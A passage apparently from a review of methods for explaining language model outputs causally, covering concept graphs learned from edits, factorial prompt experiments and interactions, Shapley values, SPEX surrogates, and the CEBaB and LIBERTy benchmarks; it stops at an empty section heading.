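The concepts' values are also a problem because they refer to the diagnoses themselves. If the model first decides from the whole description that the patient has migraine, it may then label both the headache and the light sensitivity as evidence of migraine. The labels would predict the diagnosis well and be related to each other, although neither had influenced the diagnosis. The algorithm could not draw arrows from the diagnosis to the labels, because the researchers ruled out any arrow leaving the prediction. Recording only what the text states, such as whether the headache is absent, mild or severe, would reduce this problem. Some of the film-review concepts GPT-OSS proposed, such as "recommendation" and "overall quality",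 come even closer to restating the answer and explain little about why it considers a review positive.

The way the model writes can also link two concepts. In the editing prompt's worked example, the task is to add a headache typical of migraine to a patient who has only fatigue and nausea. The example's answer adds a throbbing headache on one side that worsens with light. This is a bundled edit because it also introduces light sensitivity, but it would pass the second rule if nothing else changed. If the model often writes the two symptoms together, the algorithm may draw an arrow between them. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* distinguishes this problem from mediation, in which setting one concept leads the model to use the other.

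The rules for accepting edits can themselves create an association. Suppose that editing the fever changes the readings of fatigue and congestion independently, each half the time. If only one side effect is allowed, the program rejects the quarter of edits in which both change. Among the accepted edits, congestion changes in half the cases where fatigue stays the same but never when fatigue changes, so two independent side effects look related. Forré and Mooij's algorithm assumes that the data contain no such selection. The rule also discards evidence of strong dependencies, since an edit that shifts many readings at once is always rejected.

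All these problems are harder to detect because one model writes the edits, labels them and judges whether they succeeded. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors may carry over from one step to the next, and recommend human audits or checks by other models. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, show that models can misjudge the effects of their own edits. They asked each of seven models to edit facts about a person so that its own prediction of the person's income would change. On average, 97% of the edits worked, but only 36% did when the models had to make the smallest edit that would change the prediction. Relabelling each text, as the chains do, would catch many failed edits, but it would miss a side effect that the model doesn't notice when it labels the text.

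### Does the prediction depend on the readings?

The model makes its diagnosis in one run and labels the concepts in another, with a different prompt, so the recorded labels can't cause the diagnosis. At best, they stand in for interpretations the model forms while diagnosing. The algorithm also doesn't test the assumption that the text influences the diagnosis only through the listed concepts.

The existing data could test it. The models made their diagnoses at temperature zero, so random sampling should have almost no effect on them. If two descriptions have the same value for every concept but receive different diagnoses, either the labels are unreliable or something else in the text matters. Gemini's graph parents predict only 67% of its diagnoses. Part of the shortfall may arise because the logistic regression ignores interactions, but counting how often texts with identical labels receive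 different diagnoses would avoid that problem. Headache could be one missing influence, since it is absent from all three models' final lists.

A model's answer may not depend on the intermediate judgements it writes down first. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist, rubric or similar structure that determines the correct decision, then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. When Qwen3-14B checked facts, its verdict agreed with the checklist 86% of the time before the edit and 57% afterwards. When it graded chemistry answers, agreement fell only from 82% to 77%.

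Somov and colleagues suggest that models can often judge a claim directly, without using the checklist. But the failures largely disappeared when a program worked out what the checklist implied, so some may instead come from the difficulty of that step. The experiment shows that intermediate judgements can agree with answers that don't depend on them, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' evidence is this kind of agreement. The experiment concerns written structures, so unwritten concept readings may still influence answers.

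### Forecasting a new edit

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests check only single steps, not longer chains of arrows. A stronger test would use the graph to forecast the result of a new edit. Suppose a human editor rewrites the words about one symptom and leaves the words about the other unchanged. Three possible graphs lead to different forecasts.

| Graph | Forecast if the headache's wording changes | Forecast if the light sensitivity's wording changes |
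|---|---|---|
| headache → light sensitivity → diagnosis | The reading of light sensitivity may change, and the diagnosis changes only if it does | The reading of the headache stays the same, and the diagnosis may change |
| light sensitivity → headache → diagnosis | The reading of light sensitivity stays the same, and the diagnosis may change | The reading of the headache may change, and the diagnosis changes only if it does |
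| headache → diagnosis ← light sensitivity | The reading of light sensitivity stays the same, and the diagnosis may change | The reading of the headache stays the same, and the diagnosis may change |

The researchers would record a probability for each outcome in advance, using texts that were not used to learn the graph. They could then compare these forecasts with those from a graph with shuffled arrows. If the real graph did no better, its arrows would add nothing to the forecasts. Baseline edits that reword the headache without changing its reading would show whether the new words directly affect the other reading.

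A rougher version needs few new runs, because the chains already produce labels before and after each edit. The researchers could learn a graph from some of the chains and use it to predict the side effects of edits in the others, including the rejected edits. This would test whether the graph predicts the model's behaviour under its own edits, although the edits would still be bundled.

Sani and colleagues proposed testing a learned graph of perceived concepts by manipulating the supposed causes and checking whether the output changes as expected, but they left this for future work, and no published study appears to have done it. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, report an intervention score for graphs of concepts inside GPT-2 Medium. Their graphs score 5.65 on average, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen concepts.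 But they calculate the effect of setting a concept to zero from the graph's fitted equations, without running GPT-2 again. The score therefore shows which concepts have large effects according to the graph, and it would be high even if GPT-2 behaved differently.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard to explanations that models write about their own behaviour. It tests whether an explanation helps another model predict how the output changes when someone edits the input. Explanations from untrained versions of two Qwen models did not improve the predictions made by five different models.

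Researchers have used causal models of a network's internal computation to predict what the network will output when its internal activity is changed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the method, called an interchange intervention. Researchers propose a causal model and decide which part of the network's activity should correspond to each of its variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy the relevant activity from one run into the other, and compare the network's output with the causal model's prediction. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses this method to test a proposed account of how a language model tracks what characters in a story believe.

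In these studies, researchers proposed the causal model instead of learning it from concept labels, and they needed access to the network's internals. The usual score is the share of interventions for which the causal model and the network give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score leaves out the causal model's variables, mechanisms and graph, so a causal model with the wrong arrows could still score well if its outputs were right. Forecasting the other concept readings along with the diagnosis would make such errors easier to detect.

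## What happens when features interact or effects are non-linear?

An arrow in a causal graph shows that one variable influences another, but not whether the influence depends on a third. Suppose a team tests four versions of a prompt: one with worked examples, one with an instruction to work step by step, one with both, and one with neither. The accuracies below are invented.

| | No instruction | Step-by-step instruction |
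|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60% | 72% |
| Examples | 70% | 66% |

Examples add 10 points when the prompt has no instruction and subtract 6 points when it has one, so their average effect is +2 points if the two cases count equally. The instruction adds 12 points without examples and subtracts 4 with them, for an average of +4 under the same weighting. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects of examples, −6 − 10 = −16 points.

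The examples' average effect of +2 points is correct, but none of the team's users will see a gain of 2 points. Relying on average effects also leads the team to choose a worse prompt. A model without an interaction starts from the overall mean of 67% and adds or subtracts half of each average effect. It predicts 70% for the prompt with both features, 68% for the instruction alone, 66% for the examples alone and 64% for neither. The team would therefore use both features and get 66%, when the instruction alone would give 72%. The model accounts for only 24% of the variation among the four prompts.

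Testing one feature at a time produces a different error. Starting from the plain prompt, the team would find gains of 10 and 12 points, add them, and expect 82% from the combination, which is 16 points too high.

### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment tests all the combinations, as in the table. Every run helps estimate every average effect, since half of all runs have examples and half don't. Interactions are harder to measure. With 100 independent runs of each prompt, the average effect of examples has a standard error of 4.7 points, while the 16-point interaction has a standard error of 9.4. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so the team would need 400 runs of each prompt to reduce the interaction's standard error to 4.7 points.

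The number of prompts also grows quickly with the number of features. If each of k features is either present or absent, there are 2^k combinations, or 32 for five features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

A large factorial experiment is practical if each run takes very little compute. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, asked two models to complete "3+2=". They put one of seven instructions or none before the question, along with any subset of ten solved sums, five right and five wrong. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They measured the probability that the next token was "5", so each model needed only one run per prompt.

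A regression with one coefficient for each prompt part explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment covered every combination and involved no random sampling, so the remaining variation, roughly a quarter, must come mostly from interactions. Wrong sums made both models worse, but correct ones did not always help. However, the study covers only one question, and three of the ten sums have 5 as their stated answer, which may raise the probability of "5" without the model doing any arithmetic.

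### Running only some of the combinations

When a full factorial experiment is too expensive, researchers can run a carefully chosen fraction of it, but then they can't tell some effects apart. Suppose the team adds a third feature, an expert persona, that has no effect, and tests only these four of the eight possible prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona only | 60% |
| Examples only | 70% |
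| Instruction only | 72% |
| Examples, instruction and persona | 66% |

The two prompts with the persona average 63%, and the two without it average 71%. The persona seems to lower the average by 8 points, but this difference is actually half the interaction between the examples and the instruction. The mistake can't be detected from these four results alone. Running the other four prompts would reveal it, because the persona would seem to add 8 points there.

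Running one in 2^p of the combinations mixes each effect with 2^p − 1 others, so running one in eight mixes each effect with seven. The usual justification for running only a fraction, according to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), is that the interactions mixed in are negligible. This is more plausible when they involve many features. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) shows that, with four features, a design that runs half of the combinations can mix each feature's effect only with the interaction of the other three. With five features and 16 of the 32 combinations, each feature's effect can be mixed only with the interaction of the other four, and each pair's interaction only with that of the remaining three. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) uses this design to study settings for training a model, and relies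 on its 16 runs only for the effects of single settings. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which also concerns training, warns that a small measured effect could result from two large contributions with opposite signs.

*TCARD* (2026) applies a sparse design to prompts. It screens 15 components, such as a role, a reasoning strategy or a request to check the answer, and puts exactly three in every prompt. The experiment tests 21 of the 455 possible prompts, each on the same 200 GSM8K problems with a Llama model. The 15 components form 105 pairs, so 21 results are too few to estimate all the pairwise interactions. Because every prompt has three components, an additive analysis can show only how the components compare with one another. If all 15 were 5 points more helpful, every score would rise by 15 points, just as it could if the problems were easier.

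### Three constraints on a coding prompt

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial experiment on prompt features that companies often combine. They varied three features: the output format (unspecified, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a generic developer or a detailed senior developer), and the urgency (none, a moderate appeal for care, or an emergency in which someone might lose their job). They tested all 27 combinations on 164 Python problems with five OpenAI models, producing 22,140 answers.

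For each prompt with all three constraints, they calculated

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

where Y is the share of problems solved, Y₀ is the share solved with the plain prompt, and each Δ is the effect of adding one constraint to the plain prompt. If the effects add up, I is zero.

In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combined constraints lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points more than expected from their separate effects. The largest gap was −12.2 points, or 20 problems, in GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. Gaps were larger with JSON than with XML. Both sizes of GPT-4.1 were resistant to the effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini solved more problems when the prompt required a structured format. All five models are now old, so the study is better evidence that such interactions can occur than of how large they are in current systems.

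Jadhav and colleagues call the quantity *I* a three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions between pairs. If JSON and the senior persona interacted negatively and urgency made no difference, *I* would still be negative. Their 27 prompts include all the pairs, so they could separate the pairwise interactions from the three-way one. Their significance test compares two prompts at a time, which doesn't test *I* itself. If three constraints each lowered the score by 2 points, the combined prompt would score worse than any single-constraint prompt even if the effects were additive.

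The plain prompt's score also has an outsized influence on I, because the expanded formula contains +2Y₀. If the plain prompt happens to score 1 point lower than usual on these problems, I falls by 2 points for all eight combinations. This matters more for the 3-point gaps, which amount to about five problems, than for the largest gap.

The researchers conclude from the GPT-4.1 finding that the weakness depends on a model's architecture and not its size. But OpenAI specifically optimised GPT-4.1 for following instructions, so the difference may equally come from training.

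### Two agents with ten prompts each

Other researchers looked for interactions and found none. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one language-model agent processes the input and passes its response to a second, which writes the final answer. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each agent and tested all 100 pairs on 30 questions for each of three tasks and two models, a total of 18,000 runs.

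They used analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in scores among its possible sources. The score for question k with the first agent's prompt i and the second agent's prompt j is treated as a sum:

score = overall mean + question k + prompt i + prompt j + interaction of i and j + remainder

The interaction term is the part of a pair's result that the average results of its two prompts don't account for. The table shows each source's share of the total variation. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several documents, XSum is a summarization task, and MBPP is a coding task.

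| Model | Task | Question | First agent's prompt | Second agent's prompt | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HotpotQA | 91.3% | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | XSum | 80.3% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.49% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MBPP | 19.3% | 0.60% | 0.59% | 2.15% | 77.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | HotpotQA | 75.1% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.51% | 24.2% |
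| Amazon Nova Lite | XSum | 58.4% | 0.77% | 0.22% | 0.87% | 39.7% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | MBPP | 39.9% | 0.45% | 0.16% | 1.50% | 58.0% |

The interaction often accounts for a larger share of the variation than the prompts themselves, but random variation also adds more to its share. A 10 × 10 grid allows 9 × 9 = 81 independent comparisons for the interaction and only nine for each agent's prompt, so the test divides each share by its number of comparisons. For Haiku on MBPP, this gives 2.15/81 for the interaction and 77.4/2,871 for the remainder. Their ratio, F, is 0.98, and random variation alone would produce a ratio of about 1. F was below 1 in all six cases.

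Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers can improve each agent's prompt separately. In their grids, combining each agent's best prompt came within 3.3 points of the best pair. But their significance test for interactions was more sensitive in some settings than in others. For Haiku on MBPP, it had roughly an even chance of detecting an interaction that accounted for 0.6% of the variation, as much as either agent's prompt accounted for. On HotpotQA, where there was much less unexplained variation, the test would almost certainly have detected an interaction as large as the effect of the second agent's prompt.

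The experiment also can't show whether prompts interact with questions. It ran each pair of prompts once on each question, so if a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others, the difference is included in the remainder along with random variation.

These results are compatible with those of Jadhav and colleagues, because the prompts here belong to different agents. The second agent receives only the first agent's response, not its prompt, whereas a JSON requirement and a persona in one prompt affect the same answer. Zhang and colleagues expect interactions to be more likely if agents exchange structured data such as JSON.

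### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

To explain one answer, researchers often treat each sentence or word of the prompt as a feature that can be present or absent. A document with 98 sentences then has 2⁹⁸ versions, too many to test them all. So researchers delete parts at random, rather than designing an experiment by hand, and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results.

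Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave an influential version of this method. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half and removes the rest. It doesn't generate a new answer, but calculates how probable the original answer would be given the shortened text. It repeats this for other random selections, converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits

log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

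where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including sentence i. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The researchers use log-odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, whereas a straight line can.

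With Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, the weights predicted the effects of new deletions better than attention weights or similarity of meaning did. In the 98-sentence example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

A linear surrogate does less well when sentences duplicate each other. Suppose two sentences both state the fact that answers the question, and the log-odds of the correct answer are 3 if at least one is present and −1 if both are missing. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the log-odds at 3, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time would score both at zero. The linear surrogate gives each a weight of 2, which shows that both matter, but it predicts log-odds of 4 with both sentences, 2 with either one and 0 with neither.

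### Searching for interactions

Adding a term for every pair of words would capture pairwise interactions, but a 1,000-word text has about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for the few interactions that matter. In its main example, a model classifies the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Linear methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

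SPEX writes the output as a sum in which each feature counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and each interaction counts as the product of its features. For the four prompts at the start, with e for examples and s for the step-by-step instruction, the sum is

accuracy = 67 + 1e + 2s − 4es

With both features present, the sum is 67 + 1 + 2 − 4 = 66, as it should be. With n features, such a sum has 2^n coefficients, and the problem is to find the large ones.

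SPEX deliberately mixes coefficients together, which is a drawback in fractional designs. It chooses patterns of deletions that combine the coefficients into a few hundred groups and measures the total of each group. Since only a few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the pattern of deletions, which reverses the sign of some coefficients depending on the features they involve. It identifies these features from the sequence of reversals, much as a receiver uses an error-correcting code to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the totals and looks for others.

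Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 random deletions of each text. The table shows the average R² (the share of variation the surrogate predicted). LIME, an earlier linear method, gives more weight to versions close to the original. The researchers used a small classifier for the film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B to answer the questions in HotpotQA and DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic.

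| Texts | Parts per text | LIME | All pairs included | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
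| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | too many | 0.55 | −0.23 |

SPEX always predicted better than the linear model, but a model that included all the pairs did about as well as SPEX where this was feasible. On the two question-answering tasks, SPEX still left between 37% and 45% of the variation in these rows unexplained. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, often did worse than predicting the average every time, which would give an R² of 0.

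Kang and colleagues report a larger difference for HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, where SPEX scored 0.87 and LIME 0.38. However, SPEX learned from at least 16,128 deletions, and deleting sentences from a 13-sentence text can produce only 8,192 versions, so many of the test deletions had probably appeared in training. The gap still shows that a linear model misses a lot, but SPEX may predict new deletions less accurately than its score suggests.

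SPEX also requires many model runs, 27,648 for a text of 37 to 92 parts at the setting used in the table. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by about 90%. It builds on the observation that important interactions tend to come with important smaller ones. For example, if three words matter together, pairs of those words usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones, are good at learning this kind of pattern from random deletions. ProxySPEX trains such trees, converts them into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms are enough.

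ProxySPEX predicted outputs on unseen deletions 15% to 25% better on average than a linear surrogate. The linear model stopped improving as the number of deletions grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. In simulations, ProxySPEX did poorly when a large interaction had no smaller interactions among its features.

All these scores come from texts with about half their parts missing. A surrogate can predict the outputs for such texts well and still be wrong about the full prompt with one sentence removed, which is usually the case a user cares about. Texts with half their words replaced by a placeholder are also unlike what users write.

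Interactions can be hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and it answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found that the words "trolley" (which appears twice), "pulling" and "lever" together pushed the model away from the correct answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Few cases are this clear, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers still find complex combinations of words hard to interpret. It adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX mark important words but not which ones belong together.

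### How Shapley values divide an interaction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To apply them to a prompt, the analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the opening case, adding the examples raises the score by 10 points if they are added first and lowers it by 6 if they are added after the instruction, so their Shapley value is +2. Adding the instruction raises the score by 12 points if it is added first and lowers it by 4 if it is added after the examples, so its value is +4. The two values sum to 6 points, the full difference between the plain prompt (60%) and the prompt with both features (66%).

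The same values follow from dividing the interaction equally. Alone, the features add 10 and 12 points. The interaction of −16 is split into −8 for each, which leaves +2 and +4. For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ I(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every group T that contains the feature, |T| is the number of features in the group, and I(T) is what the group adds beyond all its smaller groups. A feature's own effect counts in full, half of each pairwise interaction goes to each member, and a third of each three-way interaction.

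With two features, Shapley values equal the average effects in a factorial experiment. With three or more, the two measures can give different numbers for the same data, because a feature's average effect includes only a quarter of a three-way interaction.

Dividing the interaction equally between the features is a convention, and it doesn't show how they work together. If examples and the instruction each added 8 points alone but nothing in combination, both would have a Shapley value of zero. Removing both would not lower the score, but a user who dismissed both as useless would miss the 8 points that either one adds to the plain prompt. Reporting the interaction of −16 alongside the two Shapley values would help prevent this mistake.

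The usual formula also assumes that any combination of features is possible. Lauziere and colleagues had to adapt it because each of their prompts could contain only one of the seven instructions.

### Ceilings, thresholds and reversals

One number can be a poor description of even a single feature's effect. Suppose accuracy varies with the number of worked examples in a prompt as follows.

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
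|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 65% |

In these results, the first example adds 10 points, and going from four examples to eight lowers the score by 6. The best-fitting straight line misses both effects. It rises by only about 0.1 points per example, as if examples hardly mattered. An experiment with only two levels can't reveal such a curve either. Comparing zero examples with eight would show a gain of 5 points, but not that one example is better than eight. Detecting a curve takes at least three levels per feature, which raises the number of combinations for ten features from 1,024 to 59,049.

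Measured effects can also change direction as a feature increases. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the largest gap came with moderate urgency rather than in the emergency. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) gave models only one example when testing them on questions about charts, because two or more made the outputs inconsistent. Chen and colleagues assume that a question's score changes in proportion to each component of the prompt, which rules out a rise followed by a fall.

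Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a feature has less room to raise it when it is already high. Suppose two features each raise the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, whatever else is in the prompt. Starting from 80%, the first raises accuracy to 92%, and the second raises it to 97%. The features interact when measured in percentage points, because the second adds 5 points instead of 12, but not when measured in log-odds. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore state the scale. No change of scale could remove the interaction between examples and the instruction in the opening table, because the effect of examples changes sign depending on the instruction.

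Changing a prompt achieves little with some strong models, possibly because their scores are already near the maximum. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that automated searches for better prompts produced no statistically significant gains in accuracy on frontier reasoning models. When the researchers restricted the number of tokens, all six search methods received the lowest possible score, so the experiment could not show any difference between them. An average effect of zero at either end of the scoring range doesn't mean that the prompt is irrelevant in general.

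Token limits can also act as thresholds. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, all models except o3-mini had to finish within 512 tokens. If JSON and an expert persona each made the answer somewhat longer, the answer might fit within the limit with either one but lose the end of the program with both. This would look like an interaction between the constraints, although a higher limit would remove it. Truncation can be the whole explanation only if GPT-4.1, which had the same limit, wrote shorter answers.

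Zhang and colleagues recommend a quick test for whether there is room to improve. A developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, tries them on 20 questions and continues only if the best beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This correctly separated one task from three others in their data. But the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck. If the score difference between two equally good prompts has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the best of ten candidates will on average seem about 2.4 points better than the plain prompt, even if all are equally good. Checking the best candidate on new questions would remove this bias.

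### Does an effect carry over to other questions, tasks and models?

An interaction makes the average effect depend on the prompts in the test. If a share p of prompts already contain the step-by-step instruction, the average effect of adding examples in the opening example is

10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p

On average, adding the examples gains 8.4 points if one prompt in ten has the instruction and loses 4.4 points if nine in ten do. Two companies could therefore run the same experiment without error and reach opposite conclusions. If they report the conditional effects, +10 without the instruction and −6 with it, each can calculate the average for its own prompts. This calculation assumes that the conditional effects are the same in both companies, which fails if some unrecorded feature also interacts with the examples.

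The user's question can change a feature's effect, just as other parts of the prompt can. *p1* (2026) reports that performance differences between system prompts, the general instructions placed before a user's message, shrink as researchers average over more user prompts. It found this in both competition mathematics and a test of following instructions, and concludes that different user prompts often favour different system prompts. If one system prompt scores 10 points higher than another on half the questions and 10 points lower on the other half, their averages are equal, but choosing the better one for each question would raise the average by 5 points over using either for all of them.

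Effects also vary between similar tasks. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares nine prompt styles on three programming problems. One style had the best average on two problems, with 79 and 36 out of 100, but scored 27 on the third, where a different style led with 34. The style that came last on the first problem came third on the second. Each average comes from only nine runs, so some of these changes in rank may be due to chance. Gong and Wen's estimates also change sign between types of task.

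Changing the model can matter as much as changing the task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied six automatic prompt-optimisation methods to four tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs ended with a prompt that did worse than the original. But on HelpSteer2, where the model must rate answers against a structured rubric and reply in JSON, all six methods improved Haiku's average score, the best from 68.0 to 74.8. The researchers explain that Haiku could produce the required format but did so only when the prompt called for it. With Amazon Nova Lite, only one of the six methods helped on this task. On another task, Feedback-Bench, one method helped with Haiku and four with Nova.

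Because these effects depend on the model, older findings about formatting are hard to apply. Gong and Wen cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues as showing that minor formatting choices can cause large swings in performance. No comparable recent study appears to have measured formatting alone in the strongest current models. Newer studies usually change other things too. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on thermodynamics questions and found average accuracies between 36% and 54%, a wider range than random variation between runs would explain. But the prompts differed in their reasoning strategies and personas, so the 18-point range does not estimate the effect of formatting.

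The size of any such range also depends on how many prompts the researchers try, because adding more can only widen it. To compare the sensitivity of two models, researchers therefore need to use the same prompts and questions for both. They can treat the model as another factor in the experiment and run every prompt on both the old and new versions. The four prompts in the opening example would then give eight conditions, and the results would show whether the new version changes the effect of examples, the effect of the instruction or the interaction between them.

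## How can a causal explanation be checked?

An explanation can sound sensible and predict a model's outputs well but still be wrong about what influenced them. For example, a learned graph can fit the data with its arrows reversed, and two methods can agree because they share an error. To check a method, researchers need to compare its estimates with effects they know from another source. A positive control, such as asking a model directly for the patient's gender, provides one known effect, but it is unusually large. Benchmarks provide many known effects of more typical size.

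### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is the first large benchmark of this kind built from natural text. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different, which produced 15,089 texts in all. In a simplified example, a review describing excellent lobster and a rude waiter gets four stars. When an editor changes only the lobster, making it terrible, the review gets two. Five other people then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

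For each edited pair, the individual concept effect is

f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f is the list of probabilities that a model gives to the five possible ratings. An explanation method has to estimate this list without seeing the edited review. The benchmark also shows how the average effect on a model's predictions compares with the average effect on human ratings. The table gives both for a small BERT network, in stars, when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

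| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service affects BERT's predicted ratings more than it affects diners' own ratings. A correct explanation of BERT should therefore report an effect of 1.42 stars for service, even though 0.98 stars better describes the effect on diners' ratings.

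Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple form of matching, which looks for another real review with the desired combination of aspects. Most of the six did no better than matching, and only two had the best or joint-best result on any of three measures of error. But matching was given the direction of the aspect's change and predicted labels for every aspect, whereas several of the other methods had neither. Some of them also came from work on images or were designed only to remove a concept, not to reverse it. Most of these methods, used this way, were poor guides to BERT's behaviour, but part of the gap was due to differences in the information each method had.

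### Carrying a change through a graph

CEBaB relies on editors to decide what a review would have said if the food had been worse. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues instead use the rules of a structural causal model to determine how a change in one concept alters the others.

One of their examples is a job application from a 41-year-old woman with a high-school education, nine years of experience in digital marketing and low socioeconomic status. In the rules, education E runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and age A, work experience W and socioeconomic status S run from 0 to 2. Volunteering and certificates are 0 or 1. Each rule adds noise, rounds the result and keeps it within the allowed range. The table uses the researchers' rules, with invented noise values, to show what happens if they give this candidate a master's degree, do(E = 2).

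| Concept | Rule before noise | Noise | High school (E = 0) | Master's degree (E = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45E + 0.25A | 0.10 | 0.35, low | 1.25, medium |
| Work experience | 0.5A + 0.3E | 0.10 | 0.60, 6–10 years | 1.20, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2E + 0.3S | −0.35 | −0.35, no | 0.35, no |
| Certificates | 0.15(E + W) | 0.10 | 0.25, no | 0.55, yes |

The degree also leads to a higher socioeconomic status and a certificate, so the new application has to mention all three. Keeping the noise fixed makes this a counterfactual about the same candidate. If the noise were resampled, she might also gain or lose ten years of experience for reasons unrelated to the degree.

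GPT-4o then writes both applications. The reference effect is the difference between the studied model's outputs for the two texts. This is a total effect because it includes changes that pass through mediators, such as the certificate.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Toker and colleagues score an explanation in two ways. Suppose a model sorts applications into weak, qualified and outstanding, and an explanation method estimates how two changes would alter the model's probabilities for these labels.

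| Change | | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Measured | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Education | Estimated | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Socioeconomic status | Measured | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Socioeconomic status | Estimated | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Education minus status | Measured | −0.26 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| Education minus status | Estimated | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

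Error distance is the average of three numbers: the cosine distance between the two lists, which compares only their directions; the straight-line distance between them; and the difference between their lengths. For education, the estimate has the right direction but half the right size, so the three numbers are 0, 0.19 and 0.19, and the error distance is about 0.12. For socioeconomic status, the estimate is more than twice as large as the measured effect, but the error distance is only 0.05 because both are small.

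Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly identifies which change has the larger effect on each class. In the last two rows, the signs agree for "weak" and "outstanding" but not for "qualified", so the score is 2/3. Multiplying all the estimates by ten would leave this score unchanged but greatly increase the error distance. Order-faithfulness therefore suits methods that give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, but it does not detect estimates that are far too large.

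### Which methods came closest?

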